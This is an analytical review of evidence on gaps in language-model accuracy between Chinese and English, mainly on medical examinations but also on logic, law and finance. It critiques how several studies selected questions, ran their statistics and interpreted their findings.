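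These two figures almost certainly measure the same difference, because nearly all the Chinese-language results came from that one examination. Kasagga and colleagues suggest that the Chinese script and a shortage of Chinese training text may have lowered the scores. But scores in traditional Chinese, which came from Taiwan's examination, did not differ significantly from those in English. The largest deficit, 14.7 points, was on the Iranian medical examination. That figure comes from a single study, but a weakness in Persian can't explain it, because researchers had translated the examination into English before giving it to the model.

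### Questions chosen because models fail them

Properly paired questions can still give a misleading gap if someone selects the pairs based on the model's results. In the invented example, if only the 166 questions that the model answered correctly in English were kept, it would score 100% in English and 89.2% in Chinese. The gap would grow from 3.0 to 10.8 points without any change in the model, because the selection removes all 12 pairs that favoured Chinese.

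Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Pitfalls*, deliberately selected questions in this way to find weaknesses. They began with English questions and translated them into 16 languages. A language model then added distracting text that pointed towards a wrong answer, and translation software put the same text into the other language. A group of models answered both versions, and a pair scored higher the more often the models were right in English and wrong in the other language. The researchers kept the highest-scoring pairs, added more distracting text and repeated the process, a method known as beam search, which produced over 6,000 pairs.

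Ten models scored nearly 100% on the English versions and, on average, nearly 60 points lower on the Chinese ones. This does not estimate the usual gap, because the researchers searched for question pairs that showed a weakness. When they only translated the English questions into Chinese, no pair met their standard for a weakness. Adding distractions without a search produced a qualifying pair from 3.6% of the questions, and the full search produced one from 43.1%.

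The size of the gap also depended on which models guided the search. GPT-4o's score was about 30 points lower in Chinese when other models guided the search, and 58 points lower when GPT-4o helped guide it. The gap nearly doubled because the search found questions that GPT-4o in particular got wrong.

The researchers' university left out this distinction when it publicised the work. MBZUAI's *New method reveals major cross-lingual gaps in language models* (2025) reported that most models performed 50% worse in the other languages than in English, and that accuracy in Chinese fell by nearly 60% on average. A reader could easily conclude that a model that answers nine in ten questions correctly in English would answer only three or four in ten correctly in Chinese.

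The pairs are more useful for finding and repairing weaknesses than for measuring how often those weaknesses affect ordinary users. After Xu and colleagues trained several small models further on the Chinese pairs, the models did better on the Japanese and Korean ones. To measure frequency, researchers would need to choose the questions before seeing any model's answers.

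## Results for the same model in both languages

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 asked the same models the same questions in Chinese and English. Most of the medical studies found that models scored a few points higher in English, even on some questions first written in Chinese. The lead varies a lot between models, and on one translated Japanese exam most models did better in Chinese.

### Yes-or-no health questions

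*Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, published in September 2026, reports how 11 chatbots answered 150 questions in Chinese and English. Researchers in Beijing typed the questions into the chatbots' public websites in May 2025. Four of the models came from US developers (GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) and seven from Chinese developers (ChatGLM 4, Doubao, Qwen 3, ERNIE X1 Turbo, DeepSeek R1, Kimi k1.5 and Hunyuan T1). The yes-or-no questions, such as whether cranberries can prevent urinary tract infections, came from an English-language research competition on health misinformation. A bilingual clinician translated them into Chinese, and a colleague translated them back to check the meaning.

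Each model answered each question once per language. Together the models got 1,572 of 1,650 answers right in English (95.27%) and 1,548 in Chinese (93.82%). Each model's number of correct answers can be calculated from the accuracy percentages the study lists by question year. Seven models did better in English, led by Grok (146 of 150 against 139) and Kimi (141 against 135). ChatGPT, Doubao and ChatGLM tied, and DeepSeek got four more right in Chinese (144 against 140). A model with tied totals can still have discordant pairs, meaning questions it got right in only one language. ChatGPT had at least four, because in English it got two fewer of the 2019 questions right than in Chinese and two more of the 2022 questions.

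The abstract reports a language effect of 0.00 with a P value of .99, which looks like proof that language made no difference on average. It is actually a result for one model. The researchers fitted a regression, which estimated how the odds of a correct answer changed with the model, the language and the prompt. They chose ChatGLM, Chinese and the plain prompt as the reference categories, and they let the effect of language differ from model to model. In a regression of this kind, the coefficient for English compares the two languages for the reference model alone:

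language coefficient = ln(right ÷ wrong in English) − ln(right ÷ wrong in Chinese)

ChatGLM, the reference model, got 138 questions right and 12 wrong in each language, so the language coefficient has to be zero. Separate terms measure how the other models' language effects differ from ChatGLM's. DeepSeek's term, for example, is ln(140 ÷ 10) − ln(144 ÷ 6) = −0.54, which matches the study's table. With Grok as the reference, the same answers would have produced a language coefficient of 1.06.

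The study also reports an overall test of language, which is a better guide and gives a P value of .41. This value matches an ordinary chi-square test on the combined results from the plain prompt and a second prompt, which told the model to answer as a committee of leading scientists and doctors. The second prompt lowered accuracy in both languages and put Chinese slightly ahead, with 1,515 correct answers to 1,509 for English. For the plain prompt alone, the same test gives a P value of about .08. Neither value is exact, because the test treats all the answers as independent although the 11 models answered the same 150 questions. The results are compatible with either no overall gap or a small lead for English.

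The gap between languages can reverse when the prompt changes. Grok answered seven more questions correctly in English than in Chinese with the plain prompt, but nine more correctly in Chinese with the committee prompt.

The paper's text contains errors in some of the figures for individual models. It reports that ChatGPT answered 1,584 of 1,650 questions correctly in Chinese, but each model answered only 150 questions per language with each prompt, and the correct count is 144. The researchers seem to have averaged ChatGPT's scores for the three years and multiplied the result by 1,650. The text also reports ChatGLM's accuracy in English with the plain prompt as 88.65%, while the table lists 91.90%. These errors don't affect the overall comparison, because the counts calculated from the table add up to the published totals.

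A more serious limitation is that six of the 11 chatbots, including DeepSeek and GPT-4.5, had web search switched on. The same question may bring up different pages in Chinese and English. The scores therefore fairly reflect what a user of these websites would have got in May 2025, but they are a poor measure of what the models had learned in each language.

The researchers also rated how easy the answers were to understand, on a scale from 1 to 10. DeepSeek had the highest average of any model in Chinese, 7.92, but only 7.22 in English, a drop that stood out from the other models' results even after correction for the number of tests. The two raters had trained in medicine in Chinese and could see each answer's language, so they may have found English answers harder in general, but that would have lowered every model's English rating. A DeepSeek user who reads both languages might reasonably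 have preferred to ask in Chinese.

### Questions from the Chinese licensing examination

In *Performance benchmarking of LLMs on Chinese national medical licensing education*, Tang, Chen and Wang (2026) took 198 Chinese questions from published preparation materials for the licensing examination. Two of them, both doctors with some training in the United States, translated the questions into English. In May 2025 they tested six models: GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao-1.5-pro. Average scores across the two languages ranged from 82.8% for GPT-4o to 92.0% for Doubao.

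The effect of language was not significant (P = 0.56), and Tang and colleagues conclude that the type of question mattered and the language did not. Their scores for GPT-4o nevertheless differ quite a lot between the languages:

| GPT-4o's correct answers | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Basic knowledge (76 questions) | 74 (97.4%) | 67 (88.2%) |
| Patient cases (62) | 48 (77.4%) | 51 (82.3%) |
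| Questions sharing one list of options (60) | 48 (80.0%) | 43 (71.7%) |
| All (198) | 170 (85.9%) | 161 (81.3%) |

Both results can be true because the significance test used the six models as its units, not the 198 questions. Each model contributed one average gap, and the test checked whether the six gaps were consistently on the same side of zero. With six models, the average gap has to exceed about 1.05 times the standard deviation of the gaps to be significant. If that standard deviation were four points, for example, the average would have to exceed 4.2 points. In this study the average gap was only about a quarter of the standard deviation.

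A test like this can detect a gap that nearly all models share, but it will almost always miss a gap in only one model or gaps in opposite directions. On the questions with a shared list of options, DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.0% in Chinese and 88.3% in English, while GPT-4o scored about eight points higher in English. These two gaps nearly cancel when averaged. More questions would make the estimate of each model's gap more precise, but the test would still include only six gaps.

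GPT-4o's nine-point gap on basic knowledge is moderate evidence at best of a real difference between the languages. The model missed only two of these questions in English, so it can have answered at most two correctly only in Chinese. The questions it answered correctly in just one language must therefore have split 7 to 0, 8 to 1 or 9 to 2 in favor of English, which gives exact P values of 0.016, 0.039 and 0.065. The study has 18 combinations of model and question type, and one of them could easily show a result this unusual by chance.

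Tang and colleagues single out Doubao and the two DeepSeek models as stable across languages because each model's Chinese and English scores differed by less than five points. GPT-4o would also qualify, with an overall gap of 4.5 points.

### Newer models on questions that doctors had checked

The studies from May 2025 cover models that their developers have since replaced. *HealMed*, from August 2026, includes models from as late as June 2026. Doctors revised its Chinese text, so poor translation is less likely to explain its performance gaps.

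On the questions with fixed answers, all 14 models scored lower in Chinese than in English. The average loss was 6.5 points, much of it due to three models: Llama 3.3 lost 10.6 points, the medical model MedGemma lost 12.7, and MediPhi, a much smaller medical model, lost 21.6. Extra medical training evidently did not prevent large losses in MedGemma and MediPhi. The median loss was 4.6 points, and the five proprietary models lost 3.7 on average. DeepSeek-V3 lost the least, 2.2 points.

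The appendix gives each model's score on each dataset. The table below converts the scores into numbers of correct answers for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (released in March 2026) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (released in May 2026).

| Correct answers | GPT-5.4, English | GPT-5.4, Chinese | Opus 4.8, English | Opus 4.8, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (300 questions) | 260 | 256 | 274 | 258 |
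| Does one statement follow from another? (300) | 238 | 224 | 251 | 239 |
| All (600) | 498 | 480 | 525 | 497 |

*HealMed* averages accuracy across the six datasets with equal weight, and reports 84.2% in English and 81.8% in Chinese for GPT-5.4, and 88.8% and 83.9% for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.4 was almost as accurate in Chinese as in English on the multiple-choice questions. Most of its gap comes from the questions about whether one statement follows from another, which depend more on exact wording. Opus 4.8 was less accurate in Chinese on both kinds of question. It was still more accurate in Chinese than GPT-5.4 despite its larger gap, which is a reason not to choose a model by its gap alone.

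Chance could still explain some of these gaps. The appendix doesn't give the number of discordant pairs, but if they made up 15% of all pairs, the P value would be about 0.06 for GPT-5.4's gap and about 0.003 for Opus 4.8's.

GPT-5.4 shows the opposite pattern on the written answers, scoring higher in Chinese. The grading model, GPT-5.5, gave it an average of 4.57 out of 5 in Chinese and 4.10 in English. Google's Gemini 3 Flash also scored higher in Chinese, at 4.09 against 3.74, while DeepSeek-V3 scored lower, at 4.00 against 4.31. GPT-5.4's medical knowledge seems unlikely to be better in Chinese. In English, GPT-5.4 scored below DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024 that clearly trailed it on the fixed-answer questions, which suggests that something about its English answers, such as their length or style, lowered its score. Medical experts checked the grader's scores against their own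 in Chinese, Japanese and Thai but not in English, so the grader may be stricter in English.

### Finding errors and reading medical images

*MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests a different skill, spotting mistakes in medical writing. Its 2,116 Chinese texts come mostly from a company's unpublished medical encyclopedia. Half are correct and half contain one error, such as a claim that varicose veins can cause intermittent cardiac arrest. A model has to say whether a text contains an error and, if so, point to it. The researchers also tested two of their 20 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking, on an English translation.

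The score is F1, which combines precision (how many of the reported errors are real) with recall (how many of the real errors the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Gemini's F1 was 0.675 in English and 0.622 in Chinese. Doubao's was 0.700 in English and 0.679 in Chinese. Based on the published precision and recall, Gemini found about 60 more of the 1,058 errors in English than in Chinese and raised about 110 fewer false alarms. Doubao found about 120 more errors in English but also raised about 155 more false alarms, so it is more useful in English only if catching the extra errors matters more than avoiding the extra false alarms. Gemini was hardly usable for this task in either language because it reported errors in roughly 880 of the 1,058 correct texts in English and 990 in Chinese.

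The selection of the texts probably exaggerates the English lead. To make the test harder, He and colleagues discarded every text that seven models had all judged correctly in Chinese. The seven included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking. This kept the texts that caused errors in Chinese and removed some that might have caused errors only in English. The effect is milder than in a deliberate search for weaknesses, because a text stayed in if any one of the seven models failed on it.

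*Analyzing and Mitigating Cross-Lingual Degradation in Multilingual Medical VQA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) reports results for questions about medical images in which only the text differs between languages. Google Translate produced the Chinese from English, GPT-5.4 corrected the medical terms, and medical and language experts reviewed the result. Five models answered four types of question, and scores were higher in English for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question type. Averaged over the four types, GPT-5.4-mini scored 71.6% in English and 69.3% in Chinese, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.3% and 77.4%.

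The two Chinese-developed models, Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-14B, had the largest gaps (4.8 and 4.2 points), so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to which language it handles better. The gap also depended on the type of question. GPT-5.4-mini scored 4.5 points lower in Chinese than in English when comparing scans taken at different times, but only 0.4 points lower when combining an image with a patient's history.

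### A Japanese examination in two translations

*CoT-X* (2025) mainly studies how to pass one model's reasoning to another in shortened form, but it also tests eight open-weight models on the same questions in Chinese and English. The 7,501 multiple-choice questions were translated from Japan's licensing examinations for ten health professions, including medicine, pharmacy and dentistry. Because the questions were written in Japanese, neither version has the advantage of being the original.

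The models averaged 55.3% in Chinese, 51.4% in English and 51.2% in Japanese, and most did best in Chinese. The strongest, Qwen3-32B, scored 82.3% in Chinese and 78.3% in English. This four-point gap is about 300 questions, far too many to be due to chance.

For small models, average scores are a poor measure of medical knowledge. The smallest DeepSeek model scored 19.5% in Chinese and 13.9% in Japanese, while guessing among five options would give 20%. The Japanese score is so far below 20% that the model probably often failed to give a readable answer. Part of the Chinese lead among small models may come from better-formatted answers.

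*CoT-X* attributes the Chinese lead to the script, which carries more meaning per character and so lets a model encode medical terms more compactly. The study did not test this explanation, which fits poorly with the results of *HealMed*, where all 14 models did worse in Chinese. Another possibility is that Japanese medical terms keep their meaning better when translated into Chinese than into English, because many, such as 糖尿病 (diabetes), are written the same way in Japanese and Chinese. The choice of models could also matter, since all eight in *CoT-X* came from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

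Qwen3-32B was also tested in *HealMed*, which allows a partial check on these explanations. There it scored 4.7 points higher in English when it reasoned before answering. If Alibaba's training data had simply made the model better at medicine in Chinese, it should have done better in Chinese on both tests. The source of the questions and the quality of the translations probably account for much of the difference between the two results, although nobody has tested this by having doctors revise both translations of the Japanese questions.

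### Logic, law and finance

Outside medicine, the closest match to a paired design comes from logic. In *ChLogic*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from formal rules of inference, so neither language is the original. They used language models to express each rule in English and in five styles of Chinese, and people decided which versions to accept. The task is to determine whether a conclusion follows from the premises. The easier set has 3,000 items built from 60 logical forms, and the harder one has 2,000 built from 40.

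| Accuracy | English | Standard Chinese | Chinese with rhetorical questions | Standard Chinese translated back into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, easier set | 99.1% | 95.7% | 93.5% | 99.3% |
| GLM-5.1, easier set | 98.3% | 92.6% | 78.9% | 97.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, harder set | 96.1% | 83.1% | 69.4% | 79.0% |
| GLM-5.1, harder set | 84.7% | 81.0% | 52.3% | 63.0% |

The standard Chinese column gives the fairest comparison with English, because the rhetorical versions change the style as well as the language and the test has no English rhetorical questions for comparison. A model that judges a plain English statement correctly but gets a Chinese question beginning 难道 ("surely it isn't the case that...") wrong might get the English equivalent wrong too. GLM-5.1's 52.3% is still striking, because it is below the 55% that the tiny Qwen3-0.6B scored on the harder set in every version,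 apparently by favouring one answer regardless of the question.

On the easier set, translating the standard Chinese back into English restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. The Chinese text must therefore have contained the information the models needed, but they made less use of it in Chinese. Small words can change the logic of a Chinese sentence. For example, 只要 ("as long as") marks a sufficient condition, while 只有 ("only if") marks a necessary one. Zhou and colleagues list confusion between sufficient and necessary conditions among the common errors.

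The harder set doesn't support the same conclusion. Back-translation raised the scores of the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models by more than 20 points, but it lowered Qwen3-32B's by 4 and GLM-5.1's by 18. Translation may have blurred distinctions that the harder problems depend on, such as the difference between "everyone has someone" and "someone has everyone". These sets contain less variety than their size suggests, because each logical form appears about 50 times.

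Not every model did better in English. On the harder set, Ministral-8B, from the French company Mistral, scored 77.1% in Chinese written in a more natural style, 68.6% in English and 64.6% in standard Chinese. On one type of easier problem, which asks whether two statements are logically equivalent, it scored 94.7% in English but only 23.6% in standard Chinese. Random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the model must have been consistently misreading them.

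Paired results are harder to find in law and finance. *DLawBench* (2026) scores legal consultations under Chinese and American law separately, and *RealFin* (2026) uses an English-language examination for financial analysts and a Chinese one for accountants. Both tests change the content along with the language. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) found that models were generally more stable from run to run in English, although some other languages produced more accurate answers. This finding compares English with other languages in general and does not give a specific gap between Chinese and English.

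Developers already have a test that covers a wider range of subjects. Lin and colleagues report that OpenAI's Chinese version of the academic test MMLU contains 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, including law, accounting and physics. If a model answered 15% of the questions correctly in only one language, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between its scores would be about ±0.6 percentage points. A developer could therefore report a precise gap for every new model by publishing its Chinese and English scores from this test under the same settings. Users cannot work out the gap from an average over many languages or from a Chinese score alone.

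### The gaps side by side

The table compares each model's results in Chinese and English. A positive gap means the model did better in English. The figures for *MedFact* are F1 scores multiplied by 100, and those for *ChLogic* come from the easier set in standard Chinese.

| Study | Model | Original language | English | Chinese | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* | Average of 11 | English | 95.3 | 93.8 | +1.5 |
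| Tang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Chinese | 85.9 | 81.3 | +4.5 |
| *HealMed* | Average of 14 | English and Spanish | 79.4 | 72.9 | +6.5 |
| *HealMed* | GPT-5.4 | English and Spanish | 84.2 | 81.8 | +2.4 |
| *HealMed* | Claude Opus 4.8 | English and Spanish | 88.8 | 83.9 | +4.9 |
| He and colleagues (*MedFact*) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Chinese | 67.5 | 62.2 | +5.2 |
| He and colleagues (*MedFact*) | Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking | Chinese | 70.0 | 67.9 | +2.1 |
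| Wang and colleagues | Average of 5 | English | 67.7 | 64.4 | +3.4 |
| *CoT-X* | Average of 8 | Japanese | 51.4 | 55.3 | −3.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues (*ChLogic*) | GLM-5.1 | Neither | 98.3 | 92.6 | +5.7 |

GPT-4o on the licensing questions and the two models on *MedFact* did better in English even on material first written in Chinese, as GPT-4 did in Tong and colleagues' earlier test. Translation loss is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The newer evidence is limited because it comes from three models, one small test and one test whose selection favours English. The pattern also isn't universal, since DeepSeek-R1 did better in Chinese on part of the licensing test.

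The studies do not show the gap closing steadily as models improve. *HealMed* allows the cleanest comparison over time because all its models answered the same questions. The gap was 2.2 points for DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), 4.3 for OpenAI's o4-mini (April 2025), 4.1 for Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025), 2.4 for GPT-5.4 (March 2026), 4.9 for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and 2.8 for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026). Each model was run once, so differences of a point or two between these gaps mean little.

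These figures also age quickly. The models from the 2025 tests, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have newer successors, so their gaps are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-5.4 had already been succeeded by GPT-5.5, which *HealMed* used as its grader, and Anthropic and Google have released newer models since *HealMed* appeared. The direction of the gap has been fairly consistent across these generations, but its size in the latest models could be anywhere from negligible to several points. To find out, a user would have to test the current model on questions from their own field.

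## Rival models and answers that differ by country

On Chinese medical examinations, the gap between rival models is often larger than the gap between the same model's scores in Chinese and English. Part of the gap between models may arise because the examiners mark answers by Chinese guidelines, which can differ from American ones.

### Four models on a radiation oncology examination

The most useful evidence comes from *Knowledge localization is associated with higher performance of domestic large language models*, which tested two Chinese-developed and two US-developed models on the same 562 questions in Chinese and English. These are practice questions for the exam that Chinese radiation oncologists take to move from resident to attending doctor. One senior radiation oncologist translated them into English and another checked the translation. In November 2025 the researchers asked each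 model each question once, in a new chat with web search turned off.

| Model | Correct in Chinese | Correct in English | Language gap in points | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Max (Alibaba) | 485 (86.3%) | 468 (83.3%) | −3.0 | 0.076 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 479 (85.2%) | 454 (80.8%) | −4.5 | 0.013 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 464 (82.6%) | 462 (82.2%) | −0.4 | 0.923 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 422 (75.1%) | 428 (76.2%) | +1.1 | 0.655 |

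One radiation oncologist also sat the Chinese version and got 457 right (81.3%), though a single doctor is only a rough yardstick.

GPT-5 trailed Qwen by 63 questions in Chinese, or 11.2 points. It gained only six questions when asked in English. The switch should have removed much of the deficit if GPT-5's problem had been reading Chinese. Based on the P value of McNemar's test, the real gain could still be about five points, so language could explain a fair part of the deficit, but it probably explains much less.

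A model that knows more medicine than its rival should lead by about the same amount in Chinese and English, while a model that is weak in one language should fall behind only in that language. Qwen's lead over GPT-5 shrank from 63 questions in Chinese to 40 in English. Of that 23-question drop, 17 came from Qwen doing worse in English and six from GPT-5 doing better. DeepSeek was 15 questions ahead of Gemini in Chinese and eight behind in English, a reversal small enough to be due to chance.

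The design cannot show why Qwen still led by 40 questions in English. All the questions are about Chinese practice, so Qwen could be better at medicine in general, more accurate on Chinese guidelines, or trained on more material for this kind of examination. A matching American examination would help separate these explanations. If GPT-5 beat Qwen on it in both languages, general ability could not be the reason for Qwen's lead on the Chinese examination. The choice of models also matters, because Qwen 3 Max was Alibaba's flagship while Gemini 2.5 Flash was built for speed.

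Two radiation oncologists sorted the questions into 346 that require recall of a fact and 216 that require clinical reasoning. In Chinese, GPT-5 got 71.4% of the recall questions and 81.0% of the reasoning questions right. The researchers describe this as the pattern of the "international" models, which they say reason well but lack local knowledge. Gemini, the other US-developed model, doesn't fit that description. It got 292 recall questions right, only three fewer than Qwen, but fell behind on reasoning, with 172 against Qwen's 190.

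The comparison by country has the same weakness. In Chinese, the Chinese-developed models averaged 85.8% and the US-developed models 78.8%, a difference the study reports as highly significant. Without GPT-5, the difference would be 3.2 points. The comparison includes only two models from each country, so the result is weak evidence about Chinese and American models in general.

### Errors that would be right in another country

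To find out why GPT-5 did badly, two senior radiation oncologists read its explanations for the questions it got wrong in Chinese. They attributed 33 errors to international guidelines that differ from Chinese ones, 16 to Western statistics, and the other 27 to invented facts or faulty logic. By their count, 49 of the 76 wrong answers (64%) might be right in other countries. If GPT-5 had answered those 49 questions according to Chinese sources, it would have scored 471, closing most of the gap to Qwen's 485.

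But GPT-5 made 140 errors in Chinese, and the researchers left out 64 because the model gave no explanation or one too ambiguous to classify. The 49 guideline errors are 35% of all 140, but the true share could be as high as 81%, depending on how many of the excluded errors were of the same kind. The excluded errors may well be different, because an answer that cites an American guideline is easier to classify than a guess with no explanation. The method may therefore overstate the share of guideline errors.

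The classification also depends on knowing what the international guidelines recommend. The statistical example is convincing. GPT-5 wrote that head and neck tumours make up less than 5% of cancers, which is true in the United States. The answer key gives 5–10% for China, where cancer of the nasopharynx (the upper throat, behind the nose) is more common.

In the guideline example, the two countries' answers agree. The question concerns radiotherapy after surgery for seminoma, a testicular cancer. GPT-5 recommended 40–45 gray (the unit of radiation dose), while the answer key gives 20–30 gray for stage I, when the cancer has not spread. The study attributes GPT-5's answer to international protocols. However, the main American guideline, from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, recommends 20 gray for stage I, roughly half GPT-5's dose, and about 30 to 36 gray when the cancer has reached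 nearby lymph nodes. An American examiner would also have marked GPT-5's answer wrong.

The published example of a plain error may instead reflect a difference between textbooks. GPT-5 named "oat cell" as the most common subtype of small cell lung cancer, while the answer key has "intermediate". Both terms come from an old classification that pathologists no longer use. Two of the three published examples are therefore open to question, so the 64% is a rough estimate at best.

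The researchers analysed only GPT-5's errors, but some of Qwen's 77 errors may also be right by another country's standards. A study of social work shows why Qwen's errors need checking too. Qi, Perron and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Cultural Context*, gave eight models 160 questions in Chinese from China's national social work examination, and bilingual social workers judged the reasoning behind the wrong answers. They found the reasoning professionally sound in 59 of 196 wrong answers from Chinese-developed models (30%) and 76 of 231 from Western ones (33%). Defensible answers that don't match the answer key are evidently common in both groups, so finding many of them among GPT-5's errors does not explain why it trailed Qwen.

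The social work scores fit the idea that local rules matter. Half the questions covered law and policy, and they provide the closest available comparison of rival models on law. On that half, the Chinese-developed models had a median score of 77.0 out of 100, against 70.3 for the Western models. On applied knowledge, which depends less on Chinese statutes, the Chinese-developed models were slightly behind, at 65.5 against 67.0. Their lead in law came from two models, Baidu's ERNIE (84) and Alibaba's Qwen (83). The other two did no better than Anthropic's Claude, which scored 73. All eight models dated from 2023 or 2024.

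### DeepSeek against OpenAI

Larger gaps between OpenAI's models and their rivals appeared in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. *Evaluating the Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 Versus OpenAI Models* tested models through their public websites on the 600 questions of the 2021 medical licensing examination. R1 got 573 right and declined to answer three, all in obstetrics and gynaecology. DeepSeek-V3 got 558 right, while OpenAI's models scored much lower: o3-mini (455), GPT-4o (452) and o1 pro (450). Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 Turbo (572) and Alibaba's Qwen 3 (555) also got at least 100 more right than any of OpenAI's models.

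Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, ChatGPT 4o, and ChatGPT o1*, found similar results on practice questions for the promotion examination in cardiology. On the 300 questions with a single correct answer, DeepSeek V3 scored 93.0% and R1 93.7%, while GPT-4o scored 73.3% and o1 69.0%. All of these models now have successors, so the reasons for such large gaps will stay relevant longer than the scores.

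Language is one possible explanation for GPT-4o's deficit against V3. In the licensing study, GPT-4o's score rose from 452 to 501 when the researchers translated the examination into English. That closed a little under half of the gap, although nobody tested V3 in English. Other studies found smaller gains or none. *From algorithms to operating room* found that GPT-4, an older model, gained about one point when tested in English on a Chinese anaesthesiology examination. In *Performance of Large Language Models in the Non-English Context* (Yao, Duan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o scored about three points lower in English than in Chinese.

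| Chinese examination | Model | Asked in Chinese | Asked in English | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing, 2021 | GPT-4o | 75.3% | 83.5% | +8.2 |
| Medical licensing, practice questions (Tang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 81.3% | 85.9% | +4.5 |
| Anaesthesiology | GPT-4 | 68.4% | 69.5% | +1.1 |
| Radiation oncology | GPT-5 | 75.1% | 76.2% | +1.1 |
| Radiation oncology | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.6% | 82.2% | −0.4 |
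| Medical licensing, 2023 (Yao and colleagues) | GPT-4o | about 84% | 81.0% | about −3 |

GPT-4o's Chinese scores vary more than its English scores, which range from 81% to 86%. The eight-point gain in the top row may therefore be due more to an unusually low Chinese score in that study than to the use of English. Different examinations and translations could also account for the spread. The licensing study advises students in China to ask OpenAI's models questions in English, which seems premature.

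National differences in medicine are another possible explanation, but the evidence is mixed. In the cardiology examination, GPT-4o answered 49 fewer of the 200 general medicine questions correctly than V3 did. The 65 questions on respiratory and infectious diseases accounted for 26 of that gap. China's patients differ from America's in these fields. Tuberculosis, for example, is about 13 times as common in China. On the 100 questions about heart disease, where international practice is more uniform, GPT-4o trailed by only 11.

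The licensing results are harder to explain this way. Tuberculosis came up in 51 of the 600 questions, so it can account for at most 51 of the 121 questions by which GPT-4o trailed R1. Guidelines also affect treatment more than diagnosis, and OpenAI's models were furthest behind R1 on treatment, by 24 to 26 points, but they also trailed it by 17 to 20 points on diagnosis. A patient with typical signs of a disease has that disease in either country, so most of the diagnosis gap must have some other cause. Yao and colleagues found no sign of a local advantage on the 28 policy and ethics questions of the 2023 examination. GPT-4o got 24 right, more than any of the five Chinese-developed models, though 28 questions is a small sample.

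### Exam material in the training data

Chinese-developed models may also lead because they learned from more Chinese exam material. The 2021 licensing questions are available in a book with explanations, and the cardiology questions came from a published exercise book. If a model memorised these questions instead of learning the official textbooks, it could not answer a new question on the same topic.

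R1's written reasoning in the licensing study often referred to the textbooks of the People's Medical Publishing House, which the examination board treats as the authority on disputed points. This is weak evidence for the first kind of learning, because a model that had memorised past questions with their explanations would probably refer to the same books.

Newly written questions provide a better test of memorisation. Yao and colleagues had three physicians write 100 questions in the style of the licensing examination. The Chinese-developed model Baichuan got 86.7% on the real examination and 87% on the new questions, and GPT-4o got 83.8% and 84%. The researchers take this as evidence against memorisation. But two other models did far better on the new questions: Kimi rose from 76% to 85% and Meta's Llama from 48% to 74%. The new questions were therefore probably easier. If so, Baichuan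 and GPT-4o should have improved too, and they could have memorised some of the real examination. Because this would apply to both models, it wouldn't explain the gap between them. Nobody tested R1 or V3 on these questions.

Qi and colleagues gave the models only the answer options from the social work examination, without the questions. Claude and Qwen both got 37.5% right, with ERNIE just behind, whereas guessing would get about 20%. The models either recognised some of the options or picked up clues from their wording. Claude, a US-developed model, tied for first, so there is no sign that the Chinese-developed models had memorised more of this examination.

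A model that relies on remembered wording should also do worse when questions are translated. In the radiation oncology study, Qwen and DeepSeek scored 3.0 and 4.5 points lower in English, while Gemini's and GPT-5's scores barely changed. This pattern is consistent with memorisation, but translation errors or knowledge that is easier to recall in Chinese could also explain it. The researchers searched the web for their questions and found no direct matches, which is odd because they describe the question bank as publicly available.

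Testing rival models on newly written questions from both countries, in both languages, would distinguish between these explanations better than any test so far. Until that is done, a 20-point lead on a published Chinese examination is good evidence that a model will help with similar examinations, but weaker evidence that it knows more about treating patients in China.

### When the ranking depends on the language

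Some researchers conclude that the best model depends on the language of the question. The clearest case is *Comparing the performance of ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot in answering questions* (Yuan, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a study of liver cancer. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, ten specialists rated answers to 38 questions about two treatments that deliver chemotherapy through the liver's artery. In English, ChatGPT-4 received the top rating for 35 answers and ERNIE Bot for 28. In Chinese, ChatGPT received it for 22 and ERNIE for 34. The questions covered the same content in both languages, so topic doesn't explain the reversal. The researchers attribute ERNIE's lead in Chinese partly to databases updated in real time. If so, differences in access to current information may have contributed as well as differences in training.

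Dentistry shows a reversal of similar size, though the evidence has a different weakness. *DentalBench* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 outscored GPT-4o on Chinese multiple-choice questions, 76.1% to 64.9%, while GPT-4o led in English, 74.0% to 60.0%. All seven general-purpose Chinese-developed models scored higher on the Chinese questions than on the English ones, and all four US-developed models did the opposite. However, the two sets contain different questions. The Chinese ones come mainly from China's dental licensing examination and textbooks, and the English ones from public medical datasets. A harder set would lower every model's score, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent reversal, but familiarity with one country's examinations could explain it as easily as language.

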